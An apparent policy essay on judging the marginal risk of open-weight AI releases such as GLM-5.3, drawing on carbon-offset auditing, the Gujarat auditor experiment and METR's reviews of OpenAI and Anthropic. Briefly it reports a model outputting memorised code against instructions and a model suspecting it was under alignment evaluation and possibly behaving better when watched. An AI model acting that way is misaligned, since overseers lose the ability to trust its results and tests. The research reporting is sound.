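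Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai for customers. It had also restricted its own Mythos Preview in April on the grounds that such abilities were dangerous. But admitting that a free model nearly matched Mythos does not obviously help its sales. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3's weights and repeat Anthropic's tests, though the figure for Mythos is harder for outsiders to check.

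GLM-5.3's 12% against Mythos's 14% doesn't show that the release added nothing, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected users, so most attackers could not have used it instead. Kapoor and colleagues' rule is to compare a release with what attackers can actually use. Under that rule, the close match with Mythos counts against the release, because Z.ai gave everyone something similar to what Anthropic had tried to keep from attackers. The fairer baseline is Kimi K3, if Moonshot published it on time, plus whatever attackers could get out of public closed models. CAISI's ranking implies that GLM-5.3 was better than Kimi K3, but it doesn't show how much more an attacker could do with GLM-5.3.

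Irregular's work suggests another reason for caution about such comparisons. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the firm planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer. The model repeatedly output remembered code even when researchers told it not to. Two models could therefore get the same score on public code, one by analysing it and the other partly by remembering it, and then perform very differently on a company's private software. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory, so this doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's score relative to theirs.

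In October Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, replied to the critics that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The lack of known attacks is good evidence against an immediate catastrophe, since people would probably have noticed a wave of disasters even without knowing which model was responsible. But it is weak evidence against a moderate increase in crime. The weights had been public for only a month or two, attackers who run a model on their own machines leave its developer no record of what they did, and companies often discover a break-in months later.

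### Counting the months

If another developer would have published an equivalent model later, the release brings the harm forward. For a roughly steady rate of harm:

*added harm ≈ harm per year × months gained ÷ 12*

The months gained are the time between the release and the date when attackers would otherwise have had an equivalent model. The formula assumes that attackers switch completely to the equivalent on that date, so it leaves out anything they gain from having a choice of models afterwards.

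The stakes would be very high for an open-weight model that greatly helped amateurs make biological weapons. An AI safety researcher has guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that open-weight models this capable would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published one and closed models had good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so adding about a third of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly would add an average of 100,000 deaths a year.

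| Time until someone else publishes an equivalent | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 3,800 |
| Four months | About 33,000 |
| Seven months | About 58,000 |
| Three years | 300,000 |

These figures are averages. In nearly every case, nobody would die because of a four-month head start, but in a few cases millions would. The guess of 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because nobody knows how many people would seriously attempt such an attack. But if it is roughly right, the release would be one of the deadliest decisions a company has ever made, even if the developer were correct that someone else would have published an equivalent model within four months. The same four months would hardly matter for a model that causes a few thousand dollars of fraud a year.

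This calculation needs to include the less likely release dates as well as the most likely one, because even a modest chance that rivals hold back can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model in four months and a 20% chance that nobody does so for three years, perhaps because governments step in. The expected gap is 10.4 months, and the expected number of extra deaths is about 87,000. A developer who used only the most likely date would report 33,000.

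The value of a delay also depends on how defenders use it. Suppose an open model that exploits old software flaws would cause $20 million of damage a month until companies install fixes, which takes three months, and $5 million a month afterwards. The damage in the first year would be $105 million, so the formula gives $35 million for a four-month head start.

The real figure could be higher or lower. If companies are already installing fixes because a closed model has revealed the danger, a release four months early exposes them to the three bad months and adds $65 million of damage. If they would start only once attacks begin, they suffer three bad months whenever the release comes, so releasing early adds only four months at the lower rate, or $20 million.

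Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders so that they could use the time before attackers had a comparable model. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. Someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for much of that work.

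A developer's release can also lead others to release an equivalent model sooner. Other companies can study the published weights, copy the methods behind them or build directly on them, and a rival may hurry its own release to avoid losing users. An equivalent that appears six weeks later might otherwise have taken six months. A developer that cited those six weeks as proof that attackers gained little would be relying on a gap that its own release had shortened. The release is less likely to have shortened the gap if the second model was nearly finished before the first came out.

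### The wrong gap

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are an obvious but imperfect source for the number of months. AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months is the most detailed. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model that was almost seven months older, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations. AISI had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

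Other groups have found similar lags. Two of the estimates below come from the research group Epoch AI. One is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the other is from the group's broader index of AI capabilities.

| Source | Open models | Abilities | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
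| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

Even for one model, the measured lag depends on the tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test CAISI had created. AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

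A more basic problem is that all these figures compare open models with closed ones. They tell defenders roughly how long they have between the appearance of a dangerous ability in a closed model and its appearance in one that anyone can download. The developer of an open model who says that attackers would soon have had an equivalent needs a different figure: the time until another developer publishes equally capable weights. (A closed model could also serve as the equivalent, but only if attackers can get past its safeguards.)

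Open models can be far behind closed ones even when the wait for the next equivalent open release is short, and the reverse is also possible. If ten companies each publish a model every few months, and all of them are half a year behind the best closed models, the next equivalent may arrive within weeks. If only one company publishes models near the frontier, its latest may be just four months behind the best closed models, but it may be a year before anyone else publishes an equivalent. In the second case, the company could cite the four-month lag to make its release look harmless, although the release gives attackers an open model of that capability a year earlier than they would otherwise get one.

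Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish those of a stronger open model, Kimi K3, by 27 July. If Moonshot kept to that plan, GLM-5.2 gave attackers its capabilities less than six weeks before they would have had them from Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was probably far along by mid-June, so GLM-5.2 is unlikely to have had much influence on its release date. Z.ai could have made a good argument that GLM-5.2 added little, using Moonshot's plans as evidence, but those plans are unrelated to AISI's figure of four to seven months.

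The gap after GLM-5.3 seems to have been longer. At the end of October, about two months after its weights came out, it was still the strongest open-weight model that Irregular had tested. This is only a rough indication, because Irregular may not have tested every rival. But it suggests that a company whose model was easy to replace in June can release one in August that is much harder to replace.

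The figures also apply only to hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities, so the calculation about biological weapons uses four and seven months only as illustrations. The gap there could be much longer if, for example, most open developers remove dangerous biology from their training data and only one does not. AISI also said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai came close to Mythos on Anthropic's test within about five months, but a developer could not have relied on that before August.

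Researchers could estimate the right gap from past releases. They would choose a level of ability on a test, find the first open-weight model to reach it, and count the days until a different developer published one that also did. Later models from the same developer wouldn't count, because a company can't excuse one release by saying it would have published something similar itself. Repeating this for many levels and tests would give a range of gaps, including the rare long ones that greatly affect the expected harm. For recent levels that no other developer's open-weight model has reached, researchers would know only that the gap is at least as long as the time since the first model's release.

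A developer could add evidence about specific rivals. A public promise to publish weights by a certain date, like Moonshot's, is much stronger evidence than a general trend, although companies miss such dates and sometimes change their minds. Z.ai's own delay shows that a developer may postpone releasing a model because of its dangerous abilities. A rival with an equivalent model could do the same, so the wait for its release may be longer than past gaps between less dangerous models suggest.

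A column in Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors is futile, and that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends putting less effort into export bans and compulsory guardrails, and more into securing government and company systems. The column may well be right about the eventual outcome. But securing those systems is slow, and attackers who get such models before the work is done can use the flaws that remain. So even if the forecast is right, there is still reason to care whether the next release comes in August or December.

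## Whether someone without a stake can check the claim

Most of the evidence on marginal risk comes from people who would prefer a particular answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, Z.ai decided when GLM-5.3 was safe enough to publish, and the most alarming account of that release came from Anthropic, a competitor. An outsider could check all of this work, but the value of a check depends on who pays for it and what the checker may question. Offset schemes have required outside checks from the start, and hundreds of millions of doubtful credits still passed them.

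### What offset auditors are paid to do

An offset project needs an auditor's approval before registration and again before each batch of credits is issued. Each time, in both the CDM and the voluntary market, the developer chooses the auditor from an accredited list, then negotiates and pays the fee. A developer with a dozen projects can offer an auditor years of work, and an auditor that rejects one project may not be hired for the next.

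Accreditation limits this somewhat. The CDM's board suspended three of its biggest auditors for poor work: DNV in 2008, SGS in 2009 and TÜV SÜD in 2010. All three later got their accreditation back. An auditor therefore faced only a small chance of suspension for approving a weak project, but would almost certainly annoy the client by rejecting it.

Auditors also have the narrow task of checking that the developer followed an approved method by using the right formula, surveying enough households and reporting figures that match the records. If the method allows a standard value, the auditor checks that the developer copied it correctly but seldom asks whether it is true. Verra's rules treat errors as material once they add up to 5% of the claimed cut, or 1% for large projects. A report can meet that standard and still overstate the cut by a factor of nine, because the auditor compares it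 with the method, not with the actual cut in emissions.

Registries have a decent reason to judge methods centrally. If every auditor could overrule an approved method, developers couldn't predict how many credits they would get, and they would look for the most generous auditor. But registries earn fees on the credits they issue, so they lose money by correcting a generous method, even though they are best placed to correct it.

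### How cookstove credits passed their audits

Cookstove projects give families a stove that burns less wood or charcoal. In simplified form, the number of credits is:

*credits = stoves in use × wood saved per stove × share of that wood that would not have grown back × emissions per tonne of wood*

The third quantity is there because a growing tree takes in carbon dioxide. If new trees replace the ones people burn, burning less wood does little for the climate. An invented project shows how the errors combine:

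| | In the project's report | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves handed out | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share in regular use | 90% | 60% |
| Wood saved per stove in use each year | 3 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |
| Share that would not have grown back | 90% | 30% |
| Carbon dioxide per tonne of wood | 1.5 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |
| Yearly cut in emissions | 36,450 tonnes | 4,050 tonnes |

Each figure is off by at most a factor of three, but the errors multiply, and the project gets nine times the credits it should. An auditor might not notice. Surveyors ask a sample of families whether they use the stove, and people tend to tell a visitor that they use what they were given. Many also keep using the old stove alongside the new one, which a surveyor can easily miss on a short visit. The share of wood that would not have grown back often comes from an official table, so the auditor only has to look it up.

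Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, compared five crediting methods with published research on how people use stoves and how forests regrow. They estimated that the projects in their sample had received 9.2 times too many credits on average. The largest source of error was the methods' estimate of how much wood would not have grown back. Projects using a method that meters fuel directly had received only 1.5 times too many. The researchers relied largely on typical values from earlier studies, so some individual projects may deserve more credits than they estimated, and they left additionality and leakage for further research. The credits had been through the required audits, and better-behaved auditors would still have approved most of them because the main fault was in the methods.

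In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two former officials of C-Quest Capital, an American company that ran cookstove projects in Africa and Asia, with fraud. They were Kenneth Newcombe, the former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, the former head of carbon accounting. Prosecutors alleged that company officials had altered survey data to exaggerate how much fuel the stoves saved, and had obtained credits worth tens of millions of dollars. Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, had already pleaded guilty when prosecutors announced the case, while Newcombe denied the charges. C-Quest settled with the US commodities regulator, agreeing to pay $1 million and to cancel or retire enough credits to make up for the misconduct. Prosecutors declined to charge the company because it had come forward and cooperated.

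Auditors are supposed to catch altered data, though not a generous method. They depend heavily on records the developer gives them, however, and an audit firm that wants repeat business has little reason to go back to the villages and redo the survey.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. It took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required certain factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. As with offsets, each factory chose and paid its auditor. The going price was often too low to cover a proper audit.

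Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. The regulator's side assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some factories soon afterwards, and the auditors did not know in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

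Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules in the same period and reported more honestly under the new ones, so their false readings under the old rules were evidently not due to a lack of skill.

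The factories' average emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Their owners had presumably realised that they could no longer rely on a favourable report to protect them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The experiment also concerned something that a second technician can measure again. The same reforms might well have exposed altered cookstove surveys, but a randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor would still have checked the share of wood against the official table and found that it matched. Nor could anyone measure how much forest an owner would have cleared without a project. Claims of marginal risk contain some parts that can be measured again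 and some that can't. A second team can rerun the same model on the same test, but the choice of rival models and the guess about their release dates are more like the official wood table and the forest baseline.

### What the reviewers of gpt-oss were asked

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on its testing method, although no law required it to let outsiders examine the tests.

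METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the tests. But the transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried out its method, because it had not yet done the work on gpt-oss. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI accepted suggestions only if they concerned bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain.

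METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's dangerous ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Ways to reduce the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's total of eight leaves out one that it considered only partly addressed.

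Some of the changes were substantial. METR was particularly concerned about the test on errors in published lab protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. At METR's urging, OpenAI ran extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI retested all of them on a corrected version. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, which made the simulated attacker stronger. The reviewers could not block a release, but they improved the evidence, in one case by correcting an error that made the models look more dangerous than they were.

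METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability, the level that would count as too dangerous. OpenAI replied that it reached such decisions through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. An outsider can check how gpt-oss scored but has to take OpenAI's word that the scores fell short of High.

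METR concentrated on whether attackers could push gpt-oss past OpenAI's own threshold, and did not assess the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI's claim of low marginal risk depended on a comparison with other open models, but nobody had asked METR to judge whether that was the right comparison or whether the result justified a release. In this respect METR was similar to an offset auditor, except that it could propose changes to the method.

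METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared more than two months after the weights were released. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the draft and the published paper treated the thresholds differently, on the grounds that drafts are confidential.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so outsiders can test the models only on the company's terms. It regularly writes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is acceptable, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. Those parts mostly concern misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, and AI that speeds up AI research. Although they don't address marginal risk from open weights, METR has the same difficulty as someone checking a claim about that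 risk, because the company that makes the claim also holds the evidence.

| METR's review in 2026 | What METR could use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| May, on automated research | The report and some private material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
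| October, on misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the evidence was weak |
| November, on automated research | Extensive private data | The risk was low, but Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold |

The first two rows come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and a review METR published in May (2026). Since the subjects and models differ, the table can't isolate the effect of access. The October and November reviews are more informative because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing in both.

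Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

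After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who saw only the public version would probably have been more reassured, and one with access to the monitoring system itself might have judged it weaker or stronger than Jurkovic and colleagues did. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

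Anthropic gave METR much more for the November work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and late October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, though it neither asked to try those models nor was given the chance. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

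Both versions were accurate, but the public one gave readers little idea how close the company was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but they disagreed about the warning threshold, which they thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed.

The reviewer's greater access did not give everyone else more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry, particularly for a company that thinks AI is already moving too fast. But the redactions also mean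 that readers must trust METR, which said they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

### How independent the evaluators are

METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic without pay, which removes one of the faults the Gujarat experiment corrected. But an unpaid reviewer can still lose access. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and allowed ten business days of testing, and it could edit the summary before METR signed off on the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. All four companies appear in the report, but if such an exercise became routine, readers would hear only about the companies that stayed.

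Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditing rules would probably force METR to step aside because of such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants METR.

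The reviews are some evidence against the charge about ties, since an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have told readers that one report failed to support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate. The point about authority is harder to answer. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and held no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This is far better than ten days of testing, but METR had this access only because Anthropic chose to grant it.

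Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to talk of auditing AI companies. An auditor needs a definite claim and a settled way to test it, and Cotra thinks neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Offset auditors, by contrast, have a detailed method but no authority to question it. Claims about the marginal risk of open weights are probably easier to audit than the ones Cotra has in mind. For example, "After equal fine-tuning, our model scores no higher than Kimi K2 on these five tests" is definite enough that a competent outsider could find it false.

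### What government institutes add

Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, and they can run the same tests on models from many companies. They can also write tests that no developer has seen. For example, GLM-5.2 did worse on CAISI's private programming test than Z.ai's own comparisons implied.

Their independence has limits too. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American companies, so a Chinese developer may reasonably question a ranking that places its model behind American ones. Both CAISI and Britain's AISI have generally relied on developers' cooperation to assess models before release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came in September, too late to affect Z.ai's release of the weights in August, though it was useful to anyone defending a network.

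On paper, the European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the work. Unlike METR, these evaluators have a right of access that the company can't withdraw. But the Act does not make developers wait for an evaluation before they publish a model.

Testing is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, and official evaluators are no better protected against this than anyone else.

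### Checking after the weights are out

Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can test its claims about what the model can do, without signing an agreement or asking permission. Irregular, Anthropic and Japan's AI Safety Institute all examined GLM-5.3, and their disagreements are public. Nexairi, a technology site, reports that the researcher Borislav Mavrin reproduced OpenAI's score for the smaller gpt-oss model on a programming test, getting 60.4% against OpenAI's 60.7%. Mavrin first had to work out how the model used software tools, which OpenAI had not documented.

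Repeating the study of what attackers could do with gpt-oss would be much harder. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described their fine-tuning only in outline and kept the resulting weights private to avoid helping attackers. An outsider would have to rebuild the training, which might cost millions of dollars. But a well-funded outsider could also run a comparison that OpenAI did not, by giving gpt-oss and rival open models the same extra training.

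Outside checks made after a model is released can't inform the decision to release it. If an outside laboratory discovers in October that an August release was far more dangerous than its developer believed, it can only warn suppliers and network operators and make the developer more careful next time.

### What a check before release would need

A starting point, based on the Gujarat reforms, would be for someone other than the developer to appoint the evaluator and pay a fee that covers thorough work, perhaps from a pool to which all large developers contribute. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations can test for biological weapons or advanced hacking capabilities. A fixed rotation among them would still stop developers from choosing the most agreeable one. A second team could repeat a random selection of the tests.

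The evaluator would also need a wider remit than METR had for gpt-oss. It would need to be free to question the developer's choice of rival models, add others, and ask what score would have stopped the release. Otherwise, a careful evaluator could certify a comparison that should never have been the basis for the decision, much as careful auditors certified cookstove credits.

Access should be easier to arrange for an open model than a closed one. A company that plans to release its weights in a month reveals few commercial secrets by sharing them with an evaluator now, although it would still need to guard against leaks in case it decides against release. The evaluator could then fine-tune the final model instead of reading transcripts from a different one. OpenAI advises evaluators to state how they tried to draw out a model's abilities, what software they connected it to and how much effort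 they spent, because a weak attempt makes a model look safe. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's performance on simulated networks changed materially with the surrounding software.

These checks take time. OpenAI limited reviewers to changes that it could make in 14 business days, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Fine-tuning a large model and its main rivals, testing them all and repeating some of the tests would probably take longer. A delay of a month or two hurts a developer whose competitors release something every few weeks, which is a good reason to reserve such checks for the most capable open models. Evaluators would also have to be free to publish their conclusions before the release and list whatever the developer had redacted, though instructions that would help an attacker could stay secret.

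An outside body could also help determine whether someone else is about to publish an equivalent model, which no laboratory test can show. Companies keep their release plans secret, and competition law makes it risky for them to share those plans with each other. But several developers could each tell the same evaluator in confidence what they intend to publish and when. The evaluator would then report only whether an equivalent open model was likely within, say, three months. Developers might exaggerate their plans to make one another's releases look harmless, so the evaluator would also need to see the unreleased models.

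## Who must prove the claim, and how strongly

An independent evaluator with full access and plenty of time may still be unsure whether a release would add much risk, and someone has to decide anyway. In that case, the weights stay private if the developer must prove that the release adds little risk, but the developer can publish them if a government must prove harm before it can object. Evidence about the most dangerous abilities is thin, so the burden of proof may often matter more than the test results.

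### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can refuse a true claim or accept a false one.

| | Carbon offsets | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a true claim | A project that needed the money is never built, and its emissions cut is lost | People lose a useful model that would have added little risk |
| Accepting a false claim | A buyer emits more because of a cut that was not real | Attackers get help they would not otherwise have had |

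Ruan and colleagues call these errors false negatives and false positives. With the same evidence, a stricter test produces more false negatives and fewer false positives, so reducing both requires better evidence.

How strict to be depends on what each error costs. Suppose a release would bring benefits *B* if it is harmless and do net harm *H* if it is not. On average, allowing it does more good than harm if:

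*chance that the release is harmful < B ÷ (B + H)*

If the benefits are worth $100 million and the harm would be $10 billion (all figures here are invented), the limit on the probability of harm is about 1%. The developer would have to make a regulator 99% sure that the release is harmless. For a weaker model with the same benefits, whose misuse would cost $50 million, the limit is 67%, so allowing the release could make sense even if harm seemed more likely than not. A single standard of proof for every model would therefore be too lax for some and too strict for others.

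The formula doesn't account for whether a mistake can be corrected. A developer who has to wait in August can still publish in November if better evidence arrives, although users lose three months of benefits. Nobody can take back published weights that turn out to be dangerous. This is a reason to require somewhat more certainty than the formula implies, at least when better evidence is likely to arrive soon.

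### How offset schemes adjust the burden

Offset schemes formally place the burden of proof on the developer, who must make a case for additionality to receive credits. But proving additionality project by project is slow and expensive, so the schemes have introduced ways to require less proof.

One is a positive list of project types that qualify automatically. The CDM's rules for small projects treated grid-connected solar plants of up to 15 megawatts as additional without further proof, along with offshore wind and tidal power. When officials drew up the list, these technologies were so expensive that few people would have built them without help. Solar later became one of the cheapest sources of electricity in much of the world. A list saves each developer from having to prove the claim, but someone has to notice when the claim is no longer true of the whole category.

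Schemes can also give a doubtful project fewer credits. In the simulation by Ruan and colleagues, half the wind projects were additional, but a crediting rate of about 0.4 tended to cut emissions more than a rate of 0.5, which would have matched that share. When regulators in the simulation assessed each project accurately and without bias, developers with non-additional projects mostly stopped applying because they expected to be rejected. A high standard of proof can therefore deter false claims as well as catch them, but only if regulators can tell true claims from false ones.

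Newlin and Moffa (2025), in *Partial Additionality*, object that schemes classify a project as either additional or not and ignore the degree. A hydropower dam might earn 95% of its income from electricity and 5% from credits. If the 5% is enough for the dam to pass the additionality test, it receives credits for all the emissions it avoids. Newlin and Moffa would apply a discount to such projects.

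Their complaint is fair, but a project's sources of income don't show what would have happened without the credits. The whole dam is additional if the last 5% persuaded the bank to lend, and none of it is if the owner would have built it for the electricity alone. A discount based on income would be wrong in both cases, though it might be about right on average.

The Paris Agreement's Article 6.4 mechanism, which replaced the CDM, relies more on baselines that officials deliberately set low. Governments agreed its main rules in Glasgow in 2021, and these still applied in late 2026. Baselines must be conservative and below business as usual. They can be based on the best available technology that is economically feasible, the average of the best-performing comparable activities, or past emissions adjusted downwards. The supervisory body adopted a more detailed standard in 2025.

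This affects the number of credits. For example, a hypothetical cement works emitted 800 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement before the project and emits 600 with it.

| Baseline | Kilograms per tonne of cement | Credits for a million tonnes of cement |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's past emissions | 800 | 200,000 |
| Past emissions less 10% | 720 | 120,000 |
| Average of the best comparable plants | 650 | 50,000 |

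If the plant would have emitted 700 kilograms without the project, the true cut is 100,000 tonnes. The first baseline credits twice that amount, the second slightly more than the true cut, and the third half of it. With a low baseline, the scheme can work without an exact counterfactual, because most errors leave the developer with too few credits rather than harming the climate. But if the owner was going to modernise the plant anyway, even the 50,000 credits represent no real cut.

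Article 6.4 therefore keeps a separate test of additionality, which takes national laws and policies into account. The supervisory body may simplify this test for the poorest countries and small island states. The mechanism also cancels at least 2% of the credits it issues, so that each sale brings some net cut in emissions. That is far too little to make up for over-crediting on the scale Probst and colleagues found.

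### From the 2024 report to the present US policy

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, issued a report on open weights. The agency considered the marginal risks and benefits of publishing weights compared with closed models and existing technology. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act.

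This put the burden on whoever wanted to restrict a release, which was reasonable for the open models of the time. But the reasoning depends on monitoring. If the government doesn't look for evidence, "not enough evidence" can remain true however dangerous the models become. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report. CAISI has since done part of the monitoring by testing GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but no result in those tests automatically leads to a restriction.

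In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models or their publication.

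The order makes no distinction between open and closed models, but the framework for carrying it out apparently does. Three people familiar with the framework said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that exempt models might still face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability (新华网, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). The White House finished the framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so it is hard to be more definite.

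Policy on the largest developers has since become stricter. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry in late September, and that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Six frontier developers are taking part. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is carrying out the accord, and that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up an organisation to write its own safety standards. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

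In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. If the exemption reported in August still holds, a company that keeps control of its model faces more questions before release than one that permanently gives up control.

Officials had a reason for this exemption when they wrote the framework, since the best closed models were more capable than open ones. The exemption became harder to defend weeks later, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But an American rule could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing it, and Washington has not banned Chinese open-weight models outright. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American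 competitors. A bill covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

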